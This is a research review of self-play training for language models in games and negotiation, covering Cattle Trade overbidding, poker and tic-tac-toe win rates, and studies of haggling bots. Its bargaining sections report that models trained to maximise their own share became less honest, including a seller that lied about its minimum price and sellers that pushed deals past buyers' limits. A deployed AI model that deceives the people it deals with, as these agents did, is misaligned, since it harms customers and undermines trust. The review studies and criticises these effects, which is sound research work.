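The buy-right also makes it possible to estimate the cost of self-bidding. Suppose the winning bid is b and the auctioneer uses the buy-right with probability q. The bidder then receives b with probability q and pays b with probability 1 − q, so its expected change in coins is

qb − (1 − q)b = (2q − 1)b

Raising one's own bid by D therefore changes the expected result by (2q − 1)D coins, which is a loss whenever q is below one half. No player in Müller and Müller's study used the buy-right as much as half the time. When DeepSeek v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850, D was 840. With q at 0.34, the rate of the player that used the buy-right most, the expected loss is about 270 coins. In self-play, the auctioneer would be another copy of DeepSeek v3.2, which used the buy-right in only 18.2% of its decisions. The expected loss would then be about 530 coins, more than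 half of what the game's bank gives a player over a game.

This is only an illustration, because it holds q fixed while the price rises from 10 to 850. In reality, a higher bid deters the auctioneer from keeping the card, and many auctioneers could not pay 850. The bidder then gets the card more often, which partly offsets the loss, but also pays more often. If the raise reduced q from 0.34 to zero, the bidder would be 34 percentage points more likely to get the card but about 847 coins worse off on average, so the card would have to be worth about 2,500 coins to justify the raise. The last horse might be worth that much to a player who already has three good sets, but even that player could do better by raising once, to just above what the auctioneer can pay.

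A reward for winning should therefore discourage long runs of self-bids, since a model that passes earlier will have more money for the rest of the game. But a single raise of 10 coins costs only about 3 coins on average when q is 0.34, so the reward does little to discourage single raises.

### What an overbid costs

The rules penalize an overbid immediately if it wins the auction and the auctioneer chooses to sell, but the penalty takes no coins or points. The main harm to the bidder is that opponents learn how much money it has. An opponent could then win a trade challenge by offering just more than that amount. TrackerAgent, the code agent that estimates its rivals' money, is built to use this information. A weak language model may fail to use it, or lose it once the event drops out of the short list of recent events in its prompt.

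### How a mistake could survive self-play

Self-play may not remove a mistake that every copy makes, because no copy loses by it relative to the others. Overbidding could survive this way. If none of the four copies uses the information an overbid reveals, overbidding does the bidder almost no harm, and training would not discourage it. The harm appears only when the model meets an opponent like TrackerAgent, or when the copies learn to use the information.

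General overpaying could be hard to remove for a similar reason. When a player buys a card at auction, the money goes to another player, so four copies that all pay too much will get most of it back when they sell. High prices then work like inflation, and no copy falls behind the others. A copy that bid less might still gain, but training would pick up the benefit only if the copy tried this often enough. Self-bidding against silent rivals should be easier to remove, because a lone bidder who passes at 10 instead of 850 saves money however the other copies play. The habit would survive mainly in a model that almost never passes, because training would have too few examples of passing to reinforce.

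The other possibility is that the mistake happens too rarely, or loses too few points, to be distinguished from luck. Gemini 3 Flash's scores, for example, had a standard deviation of about 4,000 points. Poker researchers have the same problem. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical technique to remove much of the luck from Pluribus's results, but after 10,000 hands against professionals, the standard error was still half the size of its winnings.

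By a rough calculation, detecting a small, infrequent mistake in Cattle Trade takes far more games than detecting a large, frequent one. Losing 270 coins to a run of self-bids lowers a player's score by about 480 points, at Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 1.77 points per coin. If half of all players' games contained such a run, the difference in average score between players who made the mistake and players who didn't would reach twice its standard error after about 300 games among four copies of a model. If an overbid instead lowers the score by 100 points, which is a guess, and each player overbids in one game out of seven, as DeepSeek v3.2's measured rate implies, the same test would take about 13,000 games. The same noise affects every training update, even though a trainer doesn't wait for statistical significance before updating a model. Replaying the same deck several times would reduce the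 number of games needed if the deck is the main source of luck.

Fan and Farina identify another source of noise that better decks would not remove. In a game with hidden information, good players choose some of their moves at random, for example when deciding whether to bluff. The usual estimate of a decision's advantage therefore depends on which random moves happened to follow it. Suppose two players secretly choose heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match. If the second player chooses at random, heads and tails are equally good for the first, but each choice will look excellent half the time and terrible the other half. This noise does not fade as the players improve, because good play still requires some random moves.

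They reduce it by training a second network that receives all the hidden information and estimates the value of every action. The trainer can then average over the moves that might have followed instead of relying on those that were played. In mid-sized games, this lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with well-tuned standard methods. It would take a lot of computing resources for a language model, and methods such as GRPO dropped the second network to save memory. Without a correction like this, a self-play run could end with a model that bluffs and bids much better but overbids about as often as before.

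## Has self-play made open-weight models better players?

Self-play has made open-weight models win more often in small two-player games, including some they did not train on. Part of the gain probably came from finishing games without an invalid move. Neither of the two main studies counted strategic mistakes during play.

### Win rates against Gemini

Liu and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They trained it by self-play for 400 updates on tic-tac-toe, three-card poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that each values differently. They then tested it against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on those games and three it had not trained on. In Snake, players steer around a grid and avoid collisions. In Pig Dice, players can keep rolling for points but lose the turn's points if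 they roll a 1. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which statement is true and tries to mislead the other.

| Game | Random moves | Before self-play | After self-play | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 24.5% | 17.5% | 54.3% | 52.7% |
| Three-card poker | 31.3% | 21.5% | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| Simple Negotiation | 8.2% | 15.6% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Snake (held out) | – | 7.8% | 31.6% | 25.2% |
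| Pig Dice (held out) | – | 0.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Truth and Deception (held out) | – | 49.6% | 84.0% | 75.5% |
| Average | – | 18.7% | 59.5% | 57.6% |

The average win rate more than tripled, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model did almost as well without self-play training. That model, shown in the last column and presumably from the same Qwen3 family, averaged 57.6%, two points less than the self-play model. In Simple Negotiation, the most economic of the six games, it won 46.2% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the self-play model and 39.1% for a model trained only on that game. Liu and colleagues also applied self-play to instruction-tuned models, but for those they report scores on reasoning tests, not win rates.

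Before training, the base model did worse than random moves in tic-tac-toe and poker. Its tic-tac-toe games lasted an average of 1.69 moves, although a full game takes at least five, so many of them probably ended with an invalid answer. The Pig Dice results also suggest that the base model struggled to give valid answers. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe went from almost never winning at Pig Dice to winning 97.6% of the time, and that training teaches a model to answer in the required format but nothing about dice. Pig Dice accounts for about 40% of the rise in the six-game average.

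A win rate against a single opponent can also mislead. The model trained only on Simple Negotiation won 98.6% of its Pig Dice games against Gemini, but just 1.1% against the models trained only on tic-tac-toe or only on poker.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues report a second series of win rates, measured at several points during training, in which the finished model beats Gemini in 56.3% of negotiation games and 83.3% of tic-tac-toe games. Most of the win rates in this series are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from about 16 games each. The lower figures in the table above seem to come from many more games and are better estimates.

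### Why a model's record against itself says little

During self-play the opponent improves along with the model, which is why Liu and colleagues' model kept winning only 51% to 52% of its games against the version from 16 updates earlier.

Only games against outside opponents can show whether a model has improved, because beating the previous version doesn't guarantee beating earlier ones. If each of 25 successive versions beat the one before it 52% of the time, and these advantages accumulated, the last version would beat the first in 88% of games. But advantages need not accumulate. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, yet scissors loses to rock. Even confirming a 52% win rate would take about 2,500 games.

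### Imitation

Liu and colleagues also trained a copy of the base model to imitate 25,000 winning game records from Qwen3-32B, a model eight times larger. They tested both trained models on the original games and on harder versions.

| Game | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three training games | 18.2% | 39.1% | 47.1% |
| Tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board | 5.5% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
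| Poker with five cards | 21.9% | 28.6% | 50.1% |
| Negotiation with eight resources | 5.5% | 8.7% | 31.0% |

Imitation produced almost three quarters as much improvement as self-play on the training games, but less than a third as much on the harder versions. The self-play model did almost as well with eight resources as with the original five, while the imitation model lost most of its gain. This is the best evidence in the study that self-play teaches something more general than a set of moves. It matters for Cattle Trade because an improvement has to hold when conditions change.

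The comparison covers only one teacher and only games that the teacher won. A model that copies winners gets few examples of mistakes and their consequences.

### Fixed opponents

Self-play also did better than fixed-opponent training in Liu and colleagues' tests. Training against a player that moved at random made the model collapse, while training against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite helped only at first. The model trained against Flash Lite went from winning none of its games against that opponent to winning 62.5%.

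They interpret this rise as exploitation of a static opponent, but they count the self-play model's similar rise against Gemini 2.0 Flash as progress. The distinction is reasonable because the self-play model never trained against Gemini, so it could not have learned to exploit Gemini's particular habits. Reasoning tests support their interpretation more clearly. The models trained on poker against Mistral and Flash Lite averaged 29.6% and 33.4% respectively, below the untrained model's 34.0%, while the model trained through self-play on the same game reached 43.4%.

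Yuan and colleagues used much stronger fixed opponents, and their results are less favorable to self-play. They conclude that models need the adaptive opponent that self-play provides in order to generalize, because their fixed-opponent models mostly did worse at games they had not trained on. However, in their appendix, the tic-tac-toe model that trained against a program that searches ahead had the highest average over seven ordinary reasoning tests, at 65.9%, compared with 63.5% for the self-play model and 60.7% for the untrained one. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, it scored 50% and the self-play model scored 40%.

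How well the opponent plays may therefore matter as much as whether it learns. To remove one mistake from one game, training against a strong fixed opponent that always punishes the mistake could work better than training against a copy of the model that makes it too.

### Tests against near-perfect opponents

Yuan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, which could already reason and follow instructions, for 200 updates on tic-tac-toe, three-card poker and the cooperative card game Mini Hanabi.

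Their opponents were also better suited than Gemini to revealing mistakes. In the board games, the model faced a program that simulates many continuations before each move. In poker, it faced a player that follows an equilibrium strategy or a close approximation of one. The table shows the model's average result per game when it moved first, followed by its average when it moved second. In the board games, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, while the poker results are in chips.

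| Game | Opponent | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | search, 1,000 simulations | −0.374 / −0.687 | −0.302 / −0.450 |
| Three-card poker | equilibrium | −0.148 / −0.141 | −0.114 / −0.141 |
| Connect Four (held out) | search, 100 simulations | −0.902 / −0.998 | −0.871 / −0.979 |
| Leduc Hold'em (held out) | near-equilibrium | −0.629 / −0.691 | −0.483 / −0.487 |

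The trained model still lost nearly every game of Connect Four and kept losing at tic-tac-toe, which a careful player can always draw. The change in three-card poker is too small to distinguish from luck over 1,000 games, since every hand wins or loses at least one chip. The clearest improvement was in cooperation, where the average score in Simple Hanabi, a larger version of the training game, rose from 0.83 to 2.21 out of 6.

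Yuan and colleagues report gains of up to 28.7% in held-out games. The 28.7% is for Leduc Hold'em, measured on a scale from the worst result observed to the best possible. The raw results in their appendix imply a smaller gain of about 16 points on the scale they use for their other comparisons. The average loss fell by about a quarter, from 0.66 to 0.49 chips per game. Even this gain is uncertain, because a player can lose up to 13 chips in one hand and the paper gives no error bars.

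An eight-billion-parameter model improved more, from 7.3 to 53.9 on the Leduc scale. But it started far below the smaller model, which scored about 38 before training. The larger model may have started so low simply because many of its answers were invalid or too long, which forfeits the game under Yuan and colleagues' rules.

They also tested a model trained with Liu and colleagues' method. Moving first in three-card poker, it lost 0.301 chips per game to the equilibrium player, twice as much as untrained Qwen3-4B. It also lost more than Qwen3-4B in Leduc Hold'em. The two models may have had different starting points, so self-play did not necessarily make the model worse. But a model can evidently beat Gemini at poker half the time and still be far from playing correctly.

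### The failures that Yuan and colleagues counted

Yuan and colleagues do analyze failures, but in debates over science questions. They had the models debate questions from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The debates used a system called MAD (multi-agent debate), in which two agents argue opposite sides before a judge. Yuan and colleagues then sorted the failures into three groups, using categories from earlier work by Cemri and colleagues.

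"System design issues", such as badly formatted answers and repetition, fell by about 7% after self-play. "Inter-agent misalignment" fell by 11.5%, mainly because agents strayed from the task and ignored the other agent less often. The third group was failures to check the answer.

Paying more attention to another agent might help in Cattle Trade, where weak models adapt poorly to what their opponents hold. But learning to listen better in physics debates may not stop an agent from bidding money it doesn't have. Part of the drop may also reflect better answers, since the system's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.5%.

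### Do the skills transfer to mathematics and science?

Both studies emphasize reasoning tests more than games. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, self-play on three simple games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%. Three repeats of the self-play run gave nearly the same average. Training the model to imitate game records reached 39.7%, and doubling the number of records did not raise it further. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems reached 46.0%, slightly more than self-play.

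Models with more prior training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 74.1% to 75.9%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the games teach general habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 look for these habits in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model calculated expected values in 78% of the poker games and 28% of the mathematics solutions. A player needs expected values to decide how much to bid for an animal. However, the researchers focused on poker games that the model had won, so we can't tell from this sample whether the habit helped it win.

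Yuan and colleagues saw their largest gain when they put the trained model into AutoGen, a system in which agents work on a problem together. Its AIME score rose from 56.7% to 66.7%, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain was three more correct answers. When the same model worked alone, it solved one fewer AIME problem than before training, and its GPQA score fell from 39.4% to 34.9%. Averages over seven tests are more reliable, and these rose by 2 to 3.5 points in all three settings.

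None of these tests involves an opponent, a budget or bluffing, so they are relevant to the Cattle Trade proposal mainly as a check for side effects, such as a model that stops overbidding but can no longer do arithmetic. On the whole, self-play on games has not caused such damage when training remained stable.

### What later researchers found

Two 2026 papers repeated parts of Liu and colleagues' work and found smaller benefits. For *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the original code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average score on the same eight tests rose from about 33% to 37.5%, less than half the original gain. Its AIME 2024 score did not change, and its score on AMC, an easier competition, fell from 50% to 45%. Their training runs took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with about 200 in the original study, so shorter training may explain part of the gap.

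The rerun model also did worse than the original against Gemini 2.0 Flash in all three held-out games. It scored 0.15 in Snake (the original scored 0.32), 0.76 in Pig Dice (1.00) and 0.72 in Truth and Deception (0.84). With ten matches per game, the differences could be partly luck.

Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning can't distinguish reasoning that works elsewhere from rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen". They therefore had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in each game, and gave less weight to games with reasoning that applied only to that game. This raised the AIME 2024 score from 10% to 20% and improved all three held-out results. Their objection also applies to a model that learns to stay within its budget by memorizing prices that usually work in Cattle Trade.

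Li, Zhang and colleagues (*GameSmith*, 2026) changed the order of training by having their models imitate Qwen3-32B's play in Liu and colleagues' three games before training by self-play. On 13 reasoning tests, imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 45.5% to 60.6%, and self-play added 1.9 points. For three other models, self-play added 0.2 to 1.1 points. Imitating Qwen3-32B's solutions to non-game problems worked about as well as imitating its play, reaching 60.8%.

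So when a model has a good teacher, most of the reasoning benefit may come before self-play begins and have little to do with games. The benefit also depends on the model. Mistral-Nemo gained nothing from imitating play in the three games but more than ten points from the other problems. These results concern reasoning tests, so they do not contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that self-play produces better players than imitation.

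Li and colleagues also had a language model write 26 new games, and trained on hundreds of variants. Liu and colleagues' method of estimating the expected result became unstable in this setting because each variant came up too rarely for an accurate running average. Scores usually peaked within 40 updates, then fell well below their starting point. A replacement method that pools information across similar games prevented this drop and raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 62.5% to 64.9%. Training on many configurations of Cattle Trade could cause the same problem.

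### Do more wins mean fewer mistakes?

Better strategy is only one reason a model can start winning more. It may also stop giving invalid answers or start reading its cards correctly. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the untrained model held a jack, the lowest card in three-card poker, but reasoned as if it held a king. Training that fixed this misreading would raise the win rate without teaching the model anything about betting.

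Results against an equilibrium player are better evidence about mistakes. In three-card poker, such a player gains nothing when a model bluffs slightly too often or too rarely, but it does profit from moves that are wrong against correct play. If a model loses less to it, these mistakes must have become rarer or less damaging overall, but the result does not show which ones changed.

Yuan and colleagues' poker results don't rule out that their trained model makes an elementary mistake, calling a bet with the jack, every time it gets the chance. The call is always wrong because it loses two chips, while folding loses one. Playing second against the equilibrium player, the model lost an average of 0.141 chips per game, whereas a perfect player would gain 0.056, so the model lost about 0.2 chips per game through mistakes. Always calling with the jack would lose less than that. An equilibrium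 player who moves first bets only with a jack or a king, so the second player faces a bet while holding the jack in at most one game in six, and each call wastes one chip. The model lost exactly as much in that seat before training.

Overbidding is harder still to infer from results, because it hurts a player's results less than a bad call and happens less often. Models also had little opportunity to make a comparable mistake in the existing experiments. Yuan and colleagues' prompts list every legal move on every turn, so the model never has to work out which moves its resources allow. Simple Negotiation comes closer, since a player might offer resources it does not have, but Liu and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

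Researchers could fill part of this gap without training new models. Yuan and colleagues have released theirs, so anyone could count how often each one, before and after self-play, calls with a jack, folds a king, or fails to block a line in tic-tac-toe.

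## What does self-play do to models that bargain?

Bargaining models that could barely follow the rules or reach agreements learned to do both through self-play. A model that already closed most of its deals learned to push for a larger share, but it lost some deals and scored lower for honesty. Bargaining over a price is not zero-sum, because both sides lose when a profitable deal fails, so the theoretical guarantees for self-play don't apply.

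### A haggling game with a measurable surplus

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models haggle over cheap goods such as rice, salt and soap. Each side has a private limit. In their example, the buyer can get a kilogram of rice on the open market for $2, and the seller can sell it there for $1. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $1 gap is the surplus. A price of $1.50 splits it equally. This split is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard benchmark for dividing a surplus.

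In each round, both agents send a message and name a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint, so a bid of $1.60 and an ask of $1.40 give a price of $1.50. If no round produces a deal, neither side gains anything.

There are four information conditions: both sides know both limits, only the seller does, only the buyer does, or each side knows only its own. An agent that doesn't know the other's limit gets a range that contains it. In the actual rice games, the seller's limit lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so both sides could always accept $2.10. The other goods had a similar safe price, so every lost deal in this study was avoidable. Real markets rarely offer such a price.

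### The better-informed side gets less

Game theory predicts that the better-informed side will get most of the surplus. A seller who knows that the buyer would pay $2 can hold out for almost $2. But when each of five untrained models played against a copy of itself, the better-informed side got the smaller share. The table shows the share of the surplus that went to the side that knew both limits. Each figure covers 80 negotiations.

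| Model | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 34.5% |

The models closed at least 97.5% of their deals in every condition, so the informed side did worse mainly because of price rather than failed deals. The opening offers probably explain this. An informed seller has no reason to ask for more than the buyer's limit of $2, so it opens at or below that. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit of $1 may open far below it, for example at $0.60. If the seller opens at $2 and both concede at the same pace, they meet at $1.30 and the buyer gets 70% of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also conclude that the informed side gives way to the other's extreme opening. Elsewhere they blame the uninformed side's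 trust in false claims, which doesn't fit, because that side got the better price.

GPT-5.2 read the transcripts, with both limits in view, and scored the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). A score of 2 means the agent kept its limit to itself without misleading anyone. When only one side knew both limits, its average was between 1.0 and 1.3, which means misleading claims that stop short of lies. Some agents did lie. In one bread sale, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a limit of $1.32 told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30, and it got $2.30. GPT-5.2 also scored the uninformed side's credulity on a similar scale, and the averages ran from 2.25 to 2.69, slightly more trusting than neutral.

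### Training one side

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, with its written reasoning turned off to save computing time. The reward was the trained side's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The trainer ran each negotiation 16 times and ranked the results so that one unusual deal could not dominate an update. They ran the training separately with two algorithms, GRPO and a variant called CISPO, which limits the size of each token's update without cutting it off completely.

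Two of the three set-ups trained one side against a fixed opponent, an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B. The trained side had access to both sides' limits, while the opponent had access only to its own. The table shows the changes under these conditions, with prices and gains as fractions of the surplus.

| Trained side | Algorithm | Price | Trained side's gain | Trained side's honesty (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
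| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

In the $1 to $2 rice example, a change of −0.45 would lower the price by 45 cents. If Qwen3-8B started with roughly a third of the surplus, like the models in the earlier table, then training largely corrected the original failure, and the informed buyer ended up with most of the surplus.

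The seller trained with CISPO pushed prices up further, to an average slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers went from keeping 63% of the surplus to taking a small loss. Its deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points, so its own gain was smaller than the rise in price. The GRPO seller's deal rate fell by 13 points.

The sellers' improvement carried over to only one of the conditions they had not trained in. When both sides knew both limits, the trained sellers earned more than the untrained seller, by 37% of the surplus for GRPO and 30% for CISPO. When the seller didn't know the buyer's limit, both trained sellers still charged much more per deal but lost so many deals that they earned less than the untrained seller. The shortfall was about 5% of the surplus when the buyer knew both limits, and 10% for GRPO and 28% for CISPO when neither side knew the other's limit. The trained sellers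 had learned to demand a high price, which often fails unless the seller knows how much the buyer can pay.

### Training both sides by self-play

The third set-up used self-play, with the buyer and seller sharing a single adapter, and covered all four information conditions. Against the untrained model, the trained model bought at slightly lower prices and sold at higher ones. The effect was two to three times larger when it was the seller.

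When two trained copies bargained with each other, the price rose in three of the four conditions. It rose by between 19% and 22% of the surplus when only the buyer knew both limits, and by between 15% and 23% when neither side knew the other's. It barely moved when only the seller knew both limits. This fits the explanation based on opening offers, since a seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit is most likely to ask for more than the buyer can pay.

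The copies also closed fewer deals, so the two sides' combined gain fell. *Used Car Salesbots?* reports in its main text that this loss was up to 14% of the surplus. According to its appendix, the 14% loss occurred when a trained seller faced an untrained buyer, while two trained copies lost 8% when neither knew the other's limit. The 8% figure is probably the right one for self-play.

Self-play did less damage than training the seller alone. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 to 0.43 after self-play and by 0.74 to 0.85 after seller-only training. The two kinds of run also differed in other ways, including how much randomness the models used when choosing words. But the harm doesn't seem to come from self-play itself, since seller-only training also caused it, and all three set-ups rewarded the model only for its own share.

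### How an offer past the limit destroys value

Suppose the rice seller asks for $2.30 when the buyer's limit is $2. If the buyer sticks to its limit, there is no deal and the whole $1 surplus is lost. If the buyer gives in and bids $2.30, the seller gains $1.30 and the buyer loses 30 cents. The total is still $1, so the buyer's loss doesn't appear in the welfare figures. The seller's reward doesn't reflect the loss either, because the reward keeps rising as the price passes the buyer's limit.

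One pair of negotiations, over 5 kilograms of salt, shows the change. The seller's minimum was $4.52 and the buyer's maximum was $6.17. The untrained buyer opened at its maximum, the untrained seller asked for $5.50, and they traded at $5.84. After self-play with CISPO, the buyer opened at a better $5.50, but the seller asked for $7.00. They traded in the next round at $6.50, which was 33 cents above the buyer's maximum.

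That mistake is similar to overbidding, and in this example it appeared only after self-play. Training should discourage buyers from paying above their limits, because doing so lowers their reward, but it also encourages sellers to push for those higher prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues don't report how often trained buyers exceeded their limits, so the example doesn't show that the mistake became more common.

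### How far to trust the honesty scores

The honesty scores may partly measure prices. In the two salt negotiations, the sellers open with almost the same pleasantries about a fair price, yet GPT-5.2 gave the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained seller 0. The second round may have contained a lie, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the trained model's language stays bland while its offers change. A judge that can see both sides' limits may treat an outrageous price as dishonest.

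Another sign of this is that the untrained seller's honesty score fell by about 0.1 in three of four comparisons when it faced a trained buyer, although its parameters had not changed. The tougher opponent may have affected how the seller behaved or how the judge scored it. The size of the drop in the buyer's honesty score also depends on the training recipe. Without the ranking of results, it fell by 0.30 with GRPO and 0.18 with CISPO.

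Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not check the scores against human opinion. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared five such measures with the ratings 20 people gave to 60 dialogues. The measure most like the honesty score, a model's rating of how deceptive each statement is, had the weakest correlation with the human ratings, at 0.58. The measure with the strongest correlation, at 0.79, was how far the listener's beliefs had moved from the truth by the end of the conversation.

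The drop in honesty is large and consistent enough that it probably reflects a real change in behavior. It is unknown whether it would also occur in a larger model, or in one that reasons before it speaks. Not all of the dishonesty is a fault, since people who haggle routinely claim they can't go any lower, and bluffing with worthless cards is part of Cattle Trade. The dishonesty becomes a problem when a firm trains an agent this way and then lets it talk to customers.

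### One negotiation game with three kinds of incentive

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, by Liao, Tomlin and Klein, reports what appears to be the first direct test of how a language model's incentives affect self-play. The models played Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items. The players discuss the split and then submit secret claims. If the claims don't add up exactly to the items available, both players score zero.

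Each player's reward is its own points plus λ times the other player's points, so changing λ changes the incentives. With λ = 1 the game is fully cooperative, with λ = 0 each player is rewarded only for its own points, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

The training method was simpler than a policy gradient. GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself and was then fine-tuned on the dialogues that scored above average. This process was repeated up to ten times. Two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, scored above zero too rarely to learn from their own games.

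The table shows average scores before and after training. The human partners were crowdworkers who earned a bonus for every point.

| Incentive | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Mixed (λ = 0) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

In the competitive version, the model did not improve against GPT-4, and after training it failed to reach agreement in about 95% of preliminary games with people. The theoretical guarantee covers only this version, but the failure doesn't contradict it. Either player can secure a score of zero by refusing to agree, so a sensible player will reject any split that favors the other side, which left almost nothing for the model to learn through self-play.

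In the other two versions, the model mostly learned to finish the game. It reached a valid agreement with a copy of itself in 6.8% of games before training and more than 90% afterwards. In the mixed games with people that ended in agreement, scores did not rise with further training. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model learned to follow the instructions and keep track of the items, not to negotiate better. Only 49% of the mixed games with people ended in a split where neither player could have done better without the other doing worse.

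This is still the best evidence so far that self-play can remove a mistake like overbidding. Before training, the model broke the rules, for example by claiming more items than existed, in 14% of mixed games and 56% of cooperative ones. After training, it did so in fewer than 1%. However, the incentive to avoid these mistakes was much stronger than in Cattle Trade, because a player who kept making invalid moves ended the game with nothing. In Cattle Trade, an overbidder loses no money and can still win.

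The share of messages that lied about point values, claimed impossible items or contradicted an agreement also fell, from 27% to 6% in the mixed version. GPT-4 labelled the messages and agreed with the researchers on 92% of a sample of 100. The figure combines lies with confusion, so it doesn't show that the model became more honest in the sense that Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured. Contradictory messages led to mismatched claims and scores of zero, so selecting the better games filtered them out.

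Self-play added much less when the model had already learned from good examples. After fine-tuning on 300 games between people, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 with human partners in the mixed version. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning pull apart

Bergemann and colleagues also started with imitation, but they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on dialogues in which a different model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained with itself. They then used reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1, because they worried that two models learning together might settle into degenerate habits. They tested each stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training. In half of the test negotiations no profitable deal existed, so the right decision was to walk away.

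Imitation made the models bargain harder. As a buyer against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 22.4% to 40.8%. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 20.4%. As a seller, the larger model closed 97.3% of the possible deals before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. On most measures, the fully trained models were within two percentage points of their starting values.

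Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward, which favors closing because a closed deal earns the model its share of the surplus and walking away earns nothing. Closing deals was reasonable for the larger seller. Before training, it got 39.4% of the surplus in 97.3% of the possible deals, or about 38% overall. Imitation raised the sellers' shares to between 51% and 68%, depending on the model, the opponent and the price of the item, but only 49.3% of deals closed, so the overall share was between 25% and 34%. Reinforcement learning brought the overall share back to about 40%.

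The reward explains the smaller buyer's results less well. Imitation had raised both its share and its deal rate, which gave it about 28% of the available surplus. After reinforcement learning, its share was 20.4%, so it could not have matched that even by closing every deal. Training had reduced the surplus it captured, which it was supposed to maximize. Valid commands and consistent offers made up three fifths of the maximum reward, so the bargaining result may have had too little weight.

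The smaller model sometimes sold below its own limit when no profitable deal existed, and the frequency of this mistake followed the same pattern. The table shows how often it happened out of 400 negotiations with each opponent.

| Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation nearly stopped the smaller model from selling at a loss, but reinforcement learning brought the mistake back. The reward gave zero for the bargaining result both when the model sensibly walked away and when it sold at a loss, so the model had no incentive to distinguish the two. The larger model almost never sold at a loss at any stage.

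### When one failure replaces another

Training removed mistakes that clearly lowered the learner's reward, such as claiming items that didn't exist. It left or restored a mistake that earned the same reward as good play. New problems appeared when the model could raise its reward by taking from the other side. GPT-3.5 failed so many games in Deal or No Deal that it could gain a lot by fixing them, without taking anything from its partner. Qwen3-8B was already closing about 90% of its deals in at least one of the haggling conditions, so most of its remaining gains had to come from the other side.

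Like Miceli-Barone and colleagues, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found greedy play. It trained several open-weight models with GRPO in three games where both players were learning. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. The other two were about dividing goods. In all three, average rewards fell to the level that greedy players get.

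A selfish reward doesn't always lead to that outcome. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms against fixed buyers. With many terms, each side can give way on what it cares about least, and both can gain. The result depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. At the lower rate, 88% to 93% of what the two largest seller models gained came out of the buyer's share. At three times that rate, the figure was 48% to 55%, and the two sides' combined gain rose. Each seller was trained only once. The figures also leave out negotiations that failed before or after training, so they don't measure any value lost through failed deals.

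Cattle Trade rules out some of this damage. Every trade challenge ends with an animal changing hands, so a greedy offer cannot make a deal fall through. Self-play there is more likely to make a model bluff more, which the rules permit. A model that carried this habit into ordinary bargaining could cause the same harm as the trained sellers of salt and rice.

### Proposed remedies

Miceli-Barone and colleagues call for more careful rewards, honesty constraints enforced by a third party, or explicit training against deception, but they tested none of these. Karten and colleagues give one example of a more careful reward by including a market-health term in their buyer's reward.

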